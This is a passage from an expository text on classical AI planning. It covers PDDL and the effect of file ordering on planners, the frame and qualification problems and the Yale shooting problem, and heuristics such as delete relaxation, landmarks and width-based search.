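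Partial-order planning solves the puzzle without this help. The planner keeps a set of steps and leaves their order open until it has a reason to fix it. It records why each step is there, for example that moving C to the table uncovers A so that A can move. If another step could make a fact false while it is still needed, the planner places that step earlier or later. B must be uncovered to move onto C, and putting A on B would cover it, so B moves before A. Putting B on C would cover C, so C must move to the table before B moves. These two constraints produce the three-move plan.

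Searching forward through complete states also solves the puzzle, since three blocks have only 13 arrangements. The anomaly comes from treating goals as separate jobs, not from how STRIPS describes actions.

### Physics without advice

Before 1998, few researchers could compare their planners directly with others, because most planners had their own notation and someone had to translate the problems by hand. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the committee that designed PDDL for the first international planning competition in 1998. The committee based its manual on the one for UCPOP, a partial-order planner.

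Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, its possible actions and their effects. They left out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. They expected most planners to need some advice anyway, and suggested adding it in annotations that other planners could ignore. For example, an annotation could mark a briefcase's arrival at the office as the main effect of moving it, and its departure from home as a side effect, so that a planner would not move the briefcase just to get it out of the house.

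In the competition, the designers of five planners had less opportunity to put such advice into their code. One domain was new to all of them, and in the "mystery" domains McDermott had disguised delivery problems by giving the objects and actions meaningless names. In the first round, 52 of the 140 problems went unsolved.

Planners that shared a language still performed better on some domains than on others. Howe and Dahlman asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Of the nine planners they analysed, eight did significantly better on those domains than on the rest of the test set. This only suggests that the planners were tailored to those domains, because the developers' lists were short and probably incomplete, and the problems they chose may also have been easier. Still, a designer's knowledge of a domain might enter a planner even when the domain file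 contains no advice.

### Changing the order of the lines

A planning task is formally defined with sets of actions and preconditions, which have no order. A PDDL file has to list them in some order, but if PDDL described only the physics of a domain, that order should not matter. Howe and Dahlman tested whether it does, using 13 planners, some of them versions of the same program. They took 410 problems from the 2000 competition and made ten versions of each by shuffling the actions and their preconditions.

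Every planner solved some problems in one version but failed on them in another. The number of these problems ranged from 14 to 167 per planner. One of the two planners at the upper end solved 278 problems in at least one version but only 111 in every version. Some planners make random choices while they run, which could account for part of the variation.

Vallati and colleagues controlled for randomness more carefully in their 2020 experiment, running each test three times, using the median and fixing the random seeds where they could. They ran 12 planners on 260 problems from 13 domains, with 50 random orderings of each domain file and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each of five planners solved with the worst and best orderings for each domain, along with the sum of the medians.

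| Planner | Worst orderings | Median | Best orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 67 | 83 | 104 |
| Jasper | 96 | 101 | 133 |
| Arvandherd | 121 | 133 | 151 |
| Mercury | 103 | 104 | 107 |
| Cedalion | 144 | 144 | 145 |

The outer columns show extremes, so two ordinary files would usually differ by less, but the differences are still large enough to affect a competition. Probe ranked eighth by median speed score. Favourable orderings for Probe and poor ones for some of its rivals could have lifted it to second, while unfavourable orderings could have dropped it to eleventh.

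Vallati and colleagues think that much of the effect comes from ties. With twenty parcels waiting at A, a heuristic that counts unsatisfied goals gives the same value to loading any one of them. The program has to take one first, and many programs take the first or last in the list. Cedalion and Mercury, which are hardly affected by the order, build on Fast Downward, a planner that sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts. The sorting may explain their stability, but it would also make the order depend on the names. Renaming "drive" to "travel" would move it from first place to second, behind "load". None of these experiments changed only the names, so they do not show how much renaming matters.

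Choosing a good ordering can also help a planner. In *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models*, Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015) used a tuning program to search for good orderings for six planners in seven domains. The program learned from about 500 problems per domain, and they tested the results on about 50 others. In a domain based on the game Tetris, the planner Probe solved 51.9% of the problems, up from 16.7%. Performance hardly changed for many other combinations of planner and domain, and got worse for a few, but the best planner changed in three of the seven domains.

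One of the orderings they found is easy to interpret. In a warehouse domain called Depots, the planner Yahsp3 did best when "load" came early in the file and "drop" came late, roughly as they do in a plan. For this planner, the order of the lines acted as advice about what to try first, although the file contained no explicit advice.

A person can also deliberately add advice in the form of extra actions. A macro-operator combines several actions into one, such as loading a parcel and driving it somewhere. It makes no new state reachable, but it gives the search a shortcut. It also increases the number of ground actions. In the example with ten trucks, a hundred parcels and fifty places, this macro would add 2.5 million to the existing 125,000. Vallati and colleagues report in the 2020 paper that the position of a single macro in the file can change a planner's running time by up to a factor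 of a thousand.

PDDL does achieve McDermott's aim for the meaning of a file. Reordering the file's parts does not change which plans are valid, and a sound planner still returns only correct plans. But the order can determine whether the planner returns a plan within a time limit.

### What basic PDDL leaves out

Basic PDDL assumes that every action's outcome is certain, that the planner has all the relevant facts, and that the world changes only in discrete steps when the planner acts. Its goals describe only the final state, so they cannot directly require that the truck never pass through a particular town.

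Maria Fox and Derek Long extended the language for the 2002 competition with numerical variables and actions that take time and can overlap. A drive, for example, can last forty minutes and use ten litres of fuel. ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page from the 2004 competition's site, describes this version. Fox and Long's later PDDL+ added processes that change a quantity continuously, such as a tank filling up, and events that happen without the planner choosing them. PDDL3 added conditions on the whole course of a plan. PPDDL represents uncertain outcomes by allowing effects to have probabilities. RDDL, a separate language, also handles uncertain outcomes and can describe facts that the planner cannot observe.

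These additions often require a different kind of solver. If loading fails one time in ten, no fixed sequence of actions guarantees delivery, so the solver has to return a rule for what to do in each possible situation. Numbers can also make the set of states infinite, and Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that for many forms of numerical planning, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

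## What must be written down: the frame, ramification and qualification problems

The PDDL file for the truck contains no statement that a parcel left at A stays there while the truck drives away, because the planner's successor rule keeps every fact that an action does not delete. Green's system, which did all its planning in logic, had no such rule, so it needed axioms stating what each action leaves unchanged. Even a small problem needs a surprising number of these axioms.

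### Situations and fluents

The situation calculus of McCarthy and Hayes is a way of writing about change in first-order logic. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe that in full, so a person states only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as "truck at A". An effect axiom, like Green's rule for driving, states what holds in the situation that follows an action, here written with the function *result*:

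TruckAtA(*s*) → TruckAtB(*result*(driveAB, *s*))

Some later researchers understood "situation" differently. A contributor to *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) insisted that a situation is a finite sequence of actions, not the state of the world at one moment. On that reading, loading the parcel and unloading it again leads to a new situation, although the same five facts hold as at the start. A plan is then a term of the language, so we can state and prove theorems about plans.

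McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. Their axioms covered the effects of looking up and dialling, and in the starting situation the caller had a telephone and the other person was at home. The proof failed because nothing in the axioms ruled out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house. To exclude this, they added assumptions, which they called "quite ad hoc".

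The truck example fails in the same way at its second step. After the parcel is loaded at A, the truck has to drive, which requires it to be at A. The truck was there in the starting situation, but the axioms don't imply that it is still there after the loading. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true under every interpretation that satisfies the axioms, and an interpretation in which loading a parcel makes the truck vanish satisfies all of them.

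### From eighteen axioms to five

Green's remedy was a frame axiom for each thing that an action leaves alone, for example

TruckAtA(*result*(loadA, *s*)) ↔ TruckAtA(*s*)

The truck problem has six actions and five facts, which makes 30 pairs. Each action changes two facts. A drive changes both facts about the truck, and loading at A changes "parcel at A" and "parcel in truck". That accounts for 12 pairs, and each of the other 18 needs a frame axiom. With twenty parcels, there are 62 facts and 82 actions, which require 4,920 frame axioms. Variables shorten the list, since one axiom can cover all the parcels that a drive leaves behind, but the list still grows with the number of kinds of action times the number of kinds of fact. This is the frame problem in its original, logical form.

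According to Brachman and Levesque (2005), a solution to the frame problem should require a person to write only the effect axioms, and a systematic procedure should generate the frame axioms, preferably in a compact form. Adding an action would then mean adding only its effects, and nobody could leave out a frame axiom by accident.

Raymond Reiter's method meets this requirement by collecting the axioms under each fact. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gives every fluent *F* a single successor-state axiom. For any action *a* that is possible in *s*, it has the form

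*F*(*result*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

Here γ⁺ covers all the ways in which an action can make *F* true, and γ⁻ all the ways in which it can make *F* false. So *F* holds after an action exactly when the action has made it true, or when it held before and the action has not made it false. For "parcel in truck" the axiom is

InTruck(*result*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = loadA ∨ *a* = loadB ∨ (InTruck(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ unloadA ∧ *a* ≠ unloadB)

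If *a* is a drive, all four comparisons have known truth values and the formula simplifies to InTruck(*result*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ InTruck(*s*). This is a frame axiom. InTruck needed two of them, one for each drive, and each of the other four facts needed four. Five successor-state axioms therefore replace all 18 frame axioms, and they also contain the effects. The solver still needs an axiom for each action stating when it is possible, and it needs to be told that the six names refer to different actions. Even so, the amount of writing now grows roughly with the sum of the numbers of actions and facts rather than their product.

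The saving depends on γ⁺ and γ⁻ being complete. The axiom above implies that a parcel can get into the truck only if someone loads it. Such claims are called explanation closure, and Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* concedes that there may be no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which facts in a given domain. The claim is easy to make for a yard with one truck, but somebody has to revise it if a second driver starts work there.

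### Effects that nobody listed

STRIPS avoids the frame problem by moving persistence out of the logic and into the program. McCarthy and Hayes had similarly suggested treating an action like an assignment in a programming language, which changes one variable and leaves the rest as they were. This also saves computing time. A prover with 62 successor-state axioms has to apply 60 of them after each drive just to confirm that the facts they cover have not changed, whereas a planner leaves those facts as they are. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts.

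But the add and delete lists must then contain every change, including the indirect ones. Finding and describing these indirect changes is the ramification problem. Suppose the dispatcher wants to know which town each parcel is in, even while it is on the road. Driving from A to B now also changes the town of every parcel on board, and which parcels are on board depends on the state. Twenty parcels can make up about a million different loads, and plain STRIPS would need a separate drive action for each load. The delivery file in the previous section avoided this problem only because a parcel in the truck was not "at" any place.

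PDDL has two remedies. An effect can be conditional, as in the briefcase example. Since 2004, a domain file can also contain derived facts, which the planner recomputes in each state. For example, a parcel can be defined as being in a town if it lies there or is in a truck that is there. With either remedy, a person must first notice the dependence.

Suppose a solver is given one logical law, that a parcel in the truck is in the same town as the truck, and chooses the outcome that changes the fewest facts. When the loaded truck drives from A to B, two outcomes obey the law. The parcel can go to B, or it can stay at A and no longer be in the truck. The first outcome changes two facts about the parcel and the second only one, so the solver would conclude that the parcel had fallen out. The law doesn't specify which position determines the other. Later formalisms add this information as causal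 rules, which a solver may apply only from cause to effect. Thielscher offers another treatment in the fluent calculus, a relative of the situation calculus that updates a whole state at once.

### The Yale shooting problem

Other researchers wanted to state persistence inside the logic as a default, so that a fact stays true unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this because it is monotonic, meaning a new axiom never removes an old conclusion, while a conclusion drawn by default may have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Several nonmonotonic logics appeared around 1980, with the frame problem as one of their main intended uses.

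In McCarthy's version, a fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event in that situation. A technique called circumscription then minimizes the abnormalities. An interpretation that satisfies the axioms is minimal if no other interpretation satisfies them with a proper subset of the same abnormalities, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all the minimal interpretations. McCarthy hoped that nothing would change without a cause in these interpretations.

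Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested that hope on a very short story. (The version that people usually cite is the revised journal article of 1987.) A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. The axioms are that the gun is loaded after any loading, that shooting with a loaded gun kills the man and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive, and that normal facts persist. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting. Two minimal interpretations result:

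| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | "alive", at the shot |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive, not loaded | "loaded", at the wait |

Working forward in time gives the first row. The man stays alive through the loading and the wait, the gun stays loaded through the wait, and the shot kills him, which is abnormal. Working backward gives the second row. If nothing abnormal happens at the shot, the man survives it, so the gun cannot have been loaded. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it, which is abnormal. Each story has exactly one abnormality, and neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both are minimal. Minimizing abnormality therefore doesn't determine whether the man is alive or dead at the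 end.

Researchers already knew that two default rules could contradict each other. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, nothing follows about whether a Quaker who is a Republican is a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott were surprised that here a single rule conflicted with itself when applied at two different times. They found the same result in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

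Yoav Shoham proposed preferring interpretations in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This selects the first row, since the shot comes after the wait. But it explains the past poorly. If a parcel was at A in the morning and gone by the evening, the preference implies that it vanished at the last possible moment. Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a form of circumscription that minimises abnormality at one point at a time, in an order that a person specifies.

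Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, started from the idea that abnormality should not depend on how a situation came about. In Baker's 1991 version, a situation exists for every possible combination of facts, whether or not the story reaches it. In one of these situations the man is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting there is abnormal in every interpretation. An interpretation in which waiting unloads the gun has that abnormality and an additional one, so it is no longer minimal.

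Reiter's default logic was closer to a solution than it looked. Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Hanks and McDermott had translated McCarthy's abnormality predicate into default logic and had not tried the default that Reiter himself had proposed for persistence. The version that eventually worked uses Reiter's default and also writes the effects of actions as one-way rules, so "if the gun is loaded, the man dies" no longer yields "if the man lives, the gun was not loaded". Changing the default alone would not have been enough, because an ordinary implication still allows that backward step. Answer set solvers, which borrow their search methods from SAT solvers, can run one-way rules directly.

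Successor-state axioms avoid the puzzle because they do not minimise anything. If loading is the only way for the gun to become loaded and nothing in the story unloads it, the gun is still loaded after the wait.

Hanks and McDermott criticized the early repairs, writing that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion" and that the logic only restated it. Someone who already knew that the man should die had to find a criterion that gave that result. This is a fair complaint against a method that was supposed to work without knowledge of the problem, but it has less force against Reiter's axioms, in which a person explicitly states what can change each fact.

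### Conditions without end

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, and the qualification problem concerns what could stop the action from working. McCarthy and Hayes met both problems in their telephone example. The call could fail because the page with the number is missing, the caller is blind, the telephone company printed the wrong number, or the other person suddenly falls ill. A person can add a precondition to exclude each of these obstacles, but can always think of another. The truck's drive action requires only that the truck be at its starting point, but a real truck also needs fuel, a driver and an open road, among other things.

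They tentatively proposed an operator *normally*, so that one could write an axiom that dialling normally leads to a conversation. Circumscription makes this idea precise. Driving succeeds unless something is abnormal, and as little is abnormal as the other axioms allow. If someone later adds that the bridge is closed, and that a closed bridge is abnormal for driving, it no longer follows that the truck arrives. The axiom for driving doesn't have to change, which makes a large set of axioms easier to maintain. Someone must still supply the exception, and Hanks and McDermott note that no general procedure can determine how many minimal interpretations a set of axioms has.

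Most planners do without any of this and treat the specification as closed, so the listed preconditions are all there are. The plan is correct for the model, and a separate program handles its execution in the world. The robot for which Fikes and Nilsson built STRIPS used PLANEX, which checked after each step how much of the plan was still needed and could skip or repeat steps. A planner can also replan from the observed state. FF-Replan, which won the 2004 probabilistic planning competition, ignored the probabilities, planned as though every action had one certain outcome, and made a new plan whenever something else happened. This works well when mistakes are easy to correct, but badly when a wrong step leads to a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

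Replanning also needs a model that can represent the failure. If the bridge is closed, the truck tries to drive but stays at A with the parcel on board. Those are the same facts as before the attempt, so a deterministic planner will keep returning the same plan until someone removes the drive action or adds a fact about the bridge.

In *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque instead have a person write a program of high-level actions, with interrupts that start when given conditions become true. The language also allows for events the agent did not cause. This can make behaviour more robust, but the person now writes much of the strategy as well as the description of the world.

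### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers adopted the term "frame problem" for a wider question. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them after it acts so that they remain "roughly faithful to the world". His essay *Cognitive Wheels* tells of a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. An improved robot starts deducing all the consequences of its action and is still deducing them when the bomb explodes. A third is busy listing the consequences it has decided to ignore.

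The first robot missed a ramification, and a rule that things on a wagon move with the wagon would have prevented the mistake. The other two have a harder problem, because a program that considers only what is relevant needs a way to identify it, and relevance depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, describes a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, whereas if it is cleaning, the bare patch of shelf matters. Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows might be relevant to anything else, so any boundary drawn in advance could exclude something relevant. Fast retrieval does not answer this argument, because a program that can look up everything about bananas and mandolins still needs a reason to look up those two things. People overlook consequences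 too, but that does not explain how they draw the boundary as well as they do.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The same difficulty can arise in the truck problem if a person records, for each parcel in a depot, whether it is in the same place as the truck. These records are enough to work out where everything is, but each drive between A and B changes the entry for every parcel left behind. Assuming that facts persist saves work only if the person has chosen to record facts that rarely change.

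Shanahan judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved", and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to it. Both judgements seem right for the programs described here. A planner with five facts can check all five, so it doesn't have to work out which are relevant while it runs. A person already did that when writing the file. Fodor's argument still stands as an argument about how any person or program could decide what is relevant in general.

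### Simon on ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon had looked at this earlier stage of the work in 1973. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six features that people expect of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a mechanical test for solutions.
2. Some problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state that the solver may consider.
3. That space can also represent the possible moves.
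4. It has room for any knowledge that the solver may acquire.
5. If the problem concerns the outside world, the description of each action matches what really happens.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing.

The truck file does well on the first three but fails the fifth when it is applied to a real truck that has to cross a real bridge.

Simon found that even the standard examples are not fully well structured. A person looking for a proof in formal logic may need an idea from outside the original language, such as an analogy with another theorem. In chess nobody can compute the best move, so a program solves a different problem, maximising an approximate score, and the opponent's next move changes that problem again. Designing a house is much further from the ideal. An architect has no definite test for a good design and no complete list of possible materials (Simon's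 own list includes ice and camel hides). Drawings also predict the finished building imperfectly, as shown by the presumably unintended leaks in Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs. Simon concluded that there are hardly any well-structured problems, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers".

That invites the objection that the person who formalises the problem does the real work. Simon repeated an answer that he and Newell had given elsewhere. If the objection were right, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, because its formulation would serve for all the others. This is a reasonable answer, since missionaries and cannibals remains a puzzle after someone has written down the rules. But it also shows how useful the first formulation is, since a person who has written one domain file can reuse it for every later delivery. Simon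 granted that much of the effort goes into giving problems structure and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, though he did not measure the proportion.

He did not think structuring required a new kind of process. In his account, a problem looks ill-structured when the solver works one step at a time and draws on a very large memory, so that new alternatives and requirements keep turning up. For example, an architect may remember halfway through a design that the site floods. A program could in principle work the same way if it had such a memory. A planner has only the file, so further search will not find the bridge if the file omits it.

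## How planners compute their own heuristics

A PDDL file contains nothing like GPS's table of connections, so since the late 1990s most planners have computed their own guidance from the file. A fixed procedure simplifies the problem, solves the simplified version, and uses the cost of that solution to estimate the remaining cost in the real problem. People designed the procedure without needing to see the file, so a new domain gets its own guidance without further human work.

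Greedy best-first search ranks each state *s* by its estimate *h*(*s*) alone, while A* expands the state with the lowest *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*), where *g*(*s*) is the cost of the cheapest known path to *s*. A* returns a cheapest plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose A* were about to return a plan of cost 50 when one of cost 42 exists. Some state on the cheaper plan is still in the queue with an *f* of at most 42, so A* would have expanded that state first.

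### Ignoring deletions

The most widely used simplification is the delete relaxation. It keeps each action's preconditions and add list but drops the delete list, so facts only accumulate. After the truck drives from A to B, it counts as being at both places, and a loaded parcel counts as being both in the truck and at the depot.

To estimate the distance to the goal, a planner can first give every fact a cost. Facts that hold in the current state cost 0. Any other fact costs 1 for the cheapest action that adds it, plus the cost of that action's preconditions. The heuristic h_max charges only for the most expensive precondition, while h_add charges for all of them. The same rule then combines the goal facts. In the start state of the truck problem, the calculation is:

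| Fact | Action that adds it | h_max | h_add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at A | already true | 0 | 0 |
| Parcel at A | already true | 0 | 0 |
| Truck at B | drive | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Parcel in truck | load at A | 1 + max(0, 0) = 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Parcel at B | unload at B | 1 + max(1, 1) = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Goal: parcel at B, truck at A | | max(2, 0) = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

A planner can also build a complete plan for the relaxed problem and count its steps. Here the relaxed plan has three steps (load, drive, unload), while the real plan has four. The relaxed plan omits the drive back because "truck at A" stays true in the relaxed problem even after the truck drives away.

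The error disappears as the search advances because the planner computes each new estimate from a real state. Once the truck has left A, the relaxed plan includes the drive back. Along the shortest real plan, the relaxed plans have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 steps. Loading the parcel first lowers the estimate to 2, while driving off empty leaves it at 3.

Relaxed plans are quick to find because no action can delete a fact that another has added. The planner starts with the facts that hold now, adds everything the applicable actions add, and repeats until all the goal facts have appeared. It then works backwards from the goals. For each fact it needs, it chooses an action that adds it, then does the same for that action's preconditions. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, prove that this never requires backtracking and takes polynomial time.

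Finding the shortest relaxed plan is much harder. Suppose each action opens a depot, each depot serves several towns, and the goal is for every town to have service. It is easy to open depots until every town is served, but opening as few as possible is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is NP-hard even without deletions. His result that planning is NP-complete when actions only add facts applies to languages in which a precondition can require a fact to be false. The length of the shortest relaxed plan, written h⁺, is admissible because every real plan also works in the relaxation. Planners usually use a relaxed plan that is short but not necessarily the shortest, so their estimates are not guaranteed to be admissible.

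### Landmarks and abstractions

A landmark is a fact, or a combination such as "parcel in truck 1 or parcel in truck 2", that must hold at some point in every plan. With one truck, "parcel in truck" is a landmark. A planner can confirm this by removing every action that adds the fact and ignoring the deletions made by the remaining actions. If the goal is then unreachable, the fact is a landmark. This test is quick but can miss landmarks that exist only because actions delete facts. A complete test would be as hard as planning.

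The planner then counts the landmarks it has not yet reached. In the start state these are the following three: "parcel in truck", "truck at B" and "parcel at B". The count can be too low, since "truck at B" counts once even if the truck has to go there twenty times. It can also be too high, because one action may achieve several landmarks.

An abstraction ignores some of the distinctions between states. A pattern database is a table built from one kind of abstraction. The planner keeps a few variables, such as the position of one parcel, and computes the exact distance to the goal from every state of this smaller problem. It then looks up these distances during the search. If it keeps the parcel's position and ignores the truck, the distance is 2, which counts loading and unloading but no driving. Keeping both positions gives the correct distance, 4, but the table then covers the whole problem,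 which is feasible only because the problem is tiny.

Several tables can cover more of a large problem. If no action changes variables in more than one table, the planner can add their estimates and the sum stays admissible. No action moves two parcels, so with twenty parcels the planner can use one table for each and add their estimates of 2 to get 40. The following table compares the estimates for one parcel, twenty parcels in a large truck, and twenty parcels in a truck that holds only one at a time. All the parcels must go from A to B, and the truck must end at A.

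| Estimate in the start state | One parcel | Twenty, large truck | Twenty, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_max | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h_add | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Shortest relaxed plan (h⁺) | 3 | 41 | 41 |
| Landmarks not yet reached | 3 | 41 | 41 |
| Table for one parcel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the one-parcel tables | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| True cost | 4 | 42 | 80 |

With the large truck, h_add is too high because it counts the parcels' shared drive once per parcel. With the small truck, the relaxed plan loads all twenty parcels at once, because loading no longer deletes "truck empty". None of the estimates changes between the last two columns, although the true cost nearly doubles.

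Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, found a similar pattern when they compared heuristics with true costs in standard domains. Estimates from h⁺ and from sums of pattern databases usually grew in proportion to the true cost. Estimates from a single pattern database, or from a heuristic in the family that includes h_max, could be too low by an arbitrarily large factor. Computation time also matters, since the planner may have to compute the estimate for millions of states. Gestrin and Seipp note that more informed heuristics usually take longer per state but can save time overall by helping the planner avoid unpromising states.

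### Competition winners from FF to Scorpion Maidu

McDermott's Unpop and HSP, by Blai Bonet, Hector Geffner and a colleague, introduced this approach independently. HSP used h_add and moved at each step to a neighbouring state with the best estimate. It was competitive with the four other planners in the first competition, in 1998, when others were translating problems into SAT or searching layered graphs.

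FF, by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 competition. It searches outward from the current state, one step away and then two, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It then commits to the path that led there and searches again from the new state. In the truck problem, FF loads the parcel straight away because that lowers the estimate from 3 to 2. Driving to B leaves the estimate at 2, so FF searches one step further, finds that unloading lowers it to 1, and commits to both actions.

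FF also uses the relaxed plan to limit its search to "helpful" actions, which are those that add a fact the relaxed plan needs at its first step. Suppose a robot holds two balls that belong in the next room. It could move there or drop either ball, but only moving is helpful, so FF ignores the two drop actions. GPS used its table of connections for a similar purpose, but FF works out the connections again for each state.

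FF also abandons states that achieve a goal too early, such as one where the planner has just put A on B but the relaxed plan for putting B on C begins by taking A off again. Both this rule and the restriction to helpful actions can discard every solution, so if the fast search fails, FF starts again with a complete greedy best-first search that uses neither.

Hoffmann and Nebel developed these rules by trying out their ideas on eight benchmark domains, including Logistics and Blocksworld, and they say that this biased the planner towards those domains. They also observe that in almost all the benchmarks a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. FF's code contains nothing about parcels or blocks, but its designers' knowledge of those domains still influenced the planner, because they kept the rules that worked on them.

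Most planners soon used relaxed plans in some form, including seven of the eleven domain-independent planners at the 2002 competition and twelve of the thirteen non-optimal planners in 2004. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert 2011) describes one of the two winners in 2004. Fast Downward first translates the facts in the file into variables that can each take several values. The truck problem's five facts become two variables, the truck's position with two values and the parcel's with three, which leaves only the six sensible states.

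These variables show which parts of a problem depend on which. A parcel can move only if the truck is in the right place, but the truck can move regardless of the parcels. Fast Downward's original heuristic used this hierarchy to find a route for each parcel and then add the drives that the route required. If two variables depend on each other, the heuristic ignores some preconditions to break the cycle. Helmert traces this way of splitting up a problem back to GPS.

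LAMA, which won the 2008 competition, combines a landmark count with a version of FF's heuristic. Adding two numbers this different makes little sense, so LAMA keeps a separate queue for each and alternates between them. A state can therefore be chosen for expansion if it scores well on either heuristic. LAMA finds a first plan by greedy search, then looks for lower-cost plans with weighted A*, multiplying *h* by a weight that it lowers in later rounds.

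Richter and Westphal (2014) report in *The LAMA Planner* that LAMA's margin of victory surprised them. They had also expected the planner to do better when its estimates included action costs, but its FF heuristic worked better when it treated all actions as equally expensive. If many actions are free, for example, a cost estimate can be 0 in states still far from the goal.

In 2023, DecStar won the competition's "agile" track, which rewards speed, and Scorpion Maidu won the "satisficing" track, which accepts any valid plan but gives lower-cost plans higher scores. The 2023 competition was still the most recent one according to the 2026 revision of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025).

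### Guidance by novelty

Scorpion Maidu added width-based search to an existing planner, Scorpion. This method, which Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced in 2012, searches outward from the start and keeps only states that contain something new, without estimating the distance to the goal. At width 1, a state must contain a fact that has not been true before in the search. At width 2, it must contain a pair of facts that have not been true together before.

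The truck problem needs width 2. At width 1, the search keeps the state after loading the parcel, where "parcel in truck" is first true, and the state after driving the empty truck to B, where "truck at B" is first true. But when the loaded truck reaches B, both facts have already appeared in earlier states, so the search discards the state and never unloads the parcel. At width 2, the pair "parcel in truck, truck at B" is new, so the search keeps the state and continues to the goal.

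With twenty parcels there are 62 facts and 1,891 pairs, so a width-2 search keeps at most 1,891 of the seven billion states. This search can deliver any one parcel. Delivering all twenty in a single search would require a much greater width, and the number of combinations grows quickly with width. Planners therefore either achieve the goals one at a time, which can reintroduce the problem shown by the Sussman anomaly, or combine novelty with a goal-based heuristic.

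Lipovetzky and Geffner found that most single goals in the standard benchmarks have a width of at most 2. This is surprising, since the rule for discarding states doesn't use the goal. The rule does depend on which facts a person chose to record. If the file included the truck's odometer reading, many pointless journeys would count as new.

### Where relaxed plans mislead the search

Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, set out to explain why such a crude simplification worked so well. He proved how h⁺ behaves in 30 benchmark domains, looking for three obstacles to search. On a plateau, which he calls a bench, the search must pass through states with the same estimate before it can reach a lower one, as in the drive to B with the parcel on board. In a local minimum, it must first pass through states with higher estimates. In an unrecognised dead end, the goal is unreachable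 but a relaxed plan still exists.

One-way roads can create a deep local minimum. Suppose a truck at A holds one parcel for B and another for C. One-way roads lead from A to B and from A to C, and B and C are *n* roads apart. The relaxed plan has four steps: drive to B, drive to C, and unload both parcels. It can use both roads out of A because the truck still counts as being at A after it leaves. Once the truck actually drives to B, the relaxed plan must include all *n* roads to C and two unloadings. The estimate therefore jumps from 4 to *n* + 2, even though driving to B was the right move.

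A small Blocksworld problem has the same effect. Block B stands on block A, and a robot arm holds block C. The goal is to have B on the table with C on top of it. The robot should first put C down. But the relaxed plan puts C on B immediately and then moves B to the table, because B's top stays clear in the relaxed problem even after C is placed on it. Putting C down first raises the estimate from 3 steps to 4, so a search that follows the estimate avoids the correct move. In a version of Blocksworld without the arm, where one action moves a block directly from one place to another, h⁺ has no local minima.

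Dead ends often involve resources that run out. In the Mystery domain, trucks use up fuel that nobody can replace. The relaxed plan never consumes fuel, so the estimate can look normal even after a truck has wasted the fuel it needed.

Hoffmann's results were mostly favourable:

- 24 of the 30 domains have no unrecognised dead ends.
- In 17 of those 24, there is a fixed limit on how many steps it takes to escape a local minimum, however large the problem, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima at all.
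- In 12 of the 17, there is also a fixed limit for plateaus. FF's search would take only polynomial time in these 12 if it had the exact value of h⁺.

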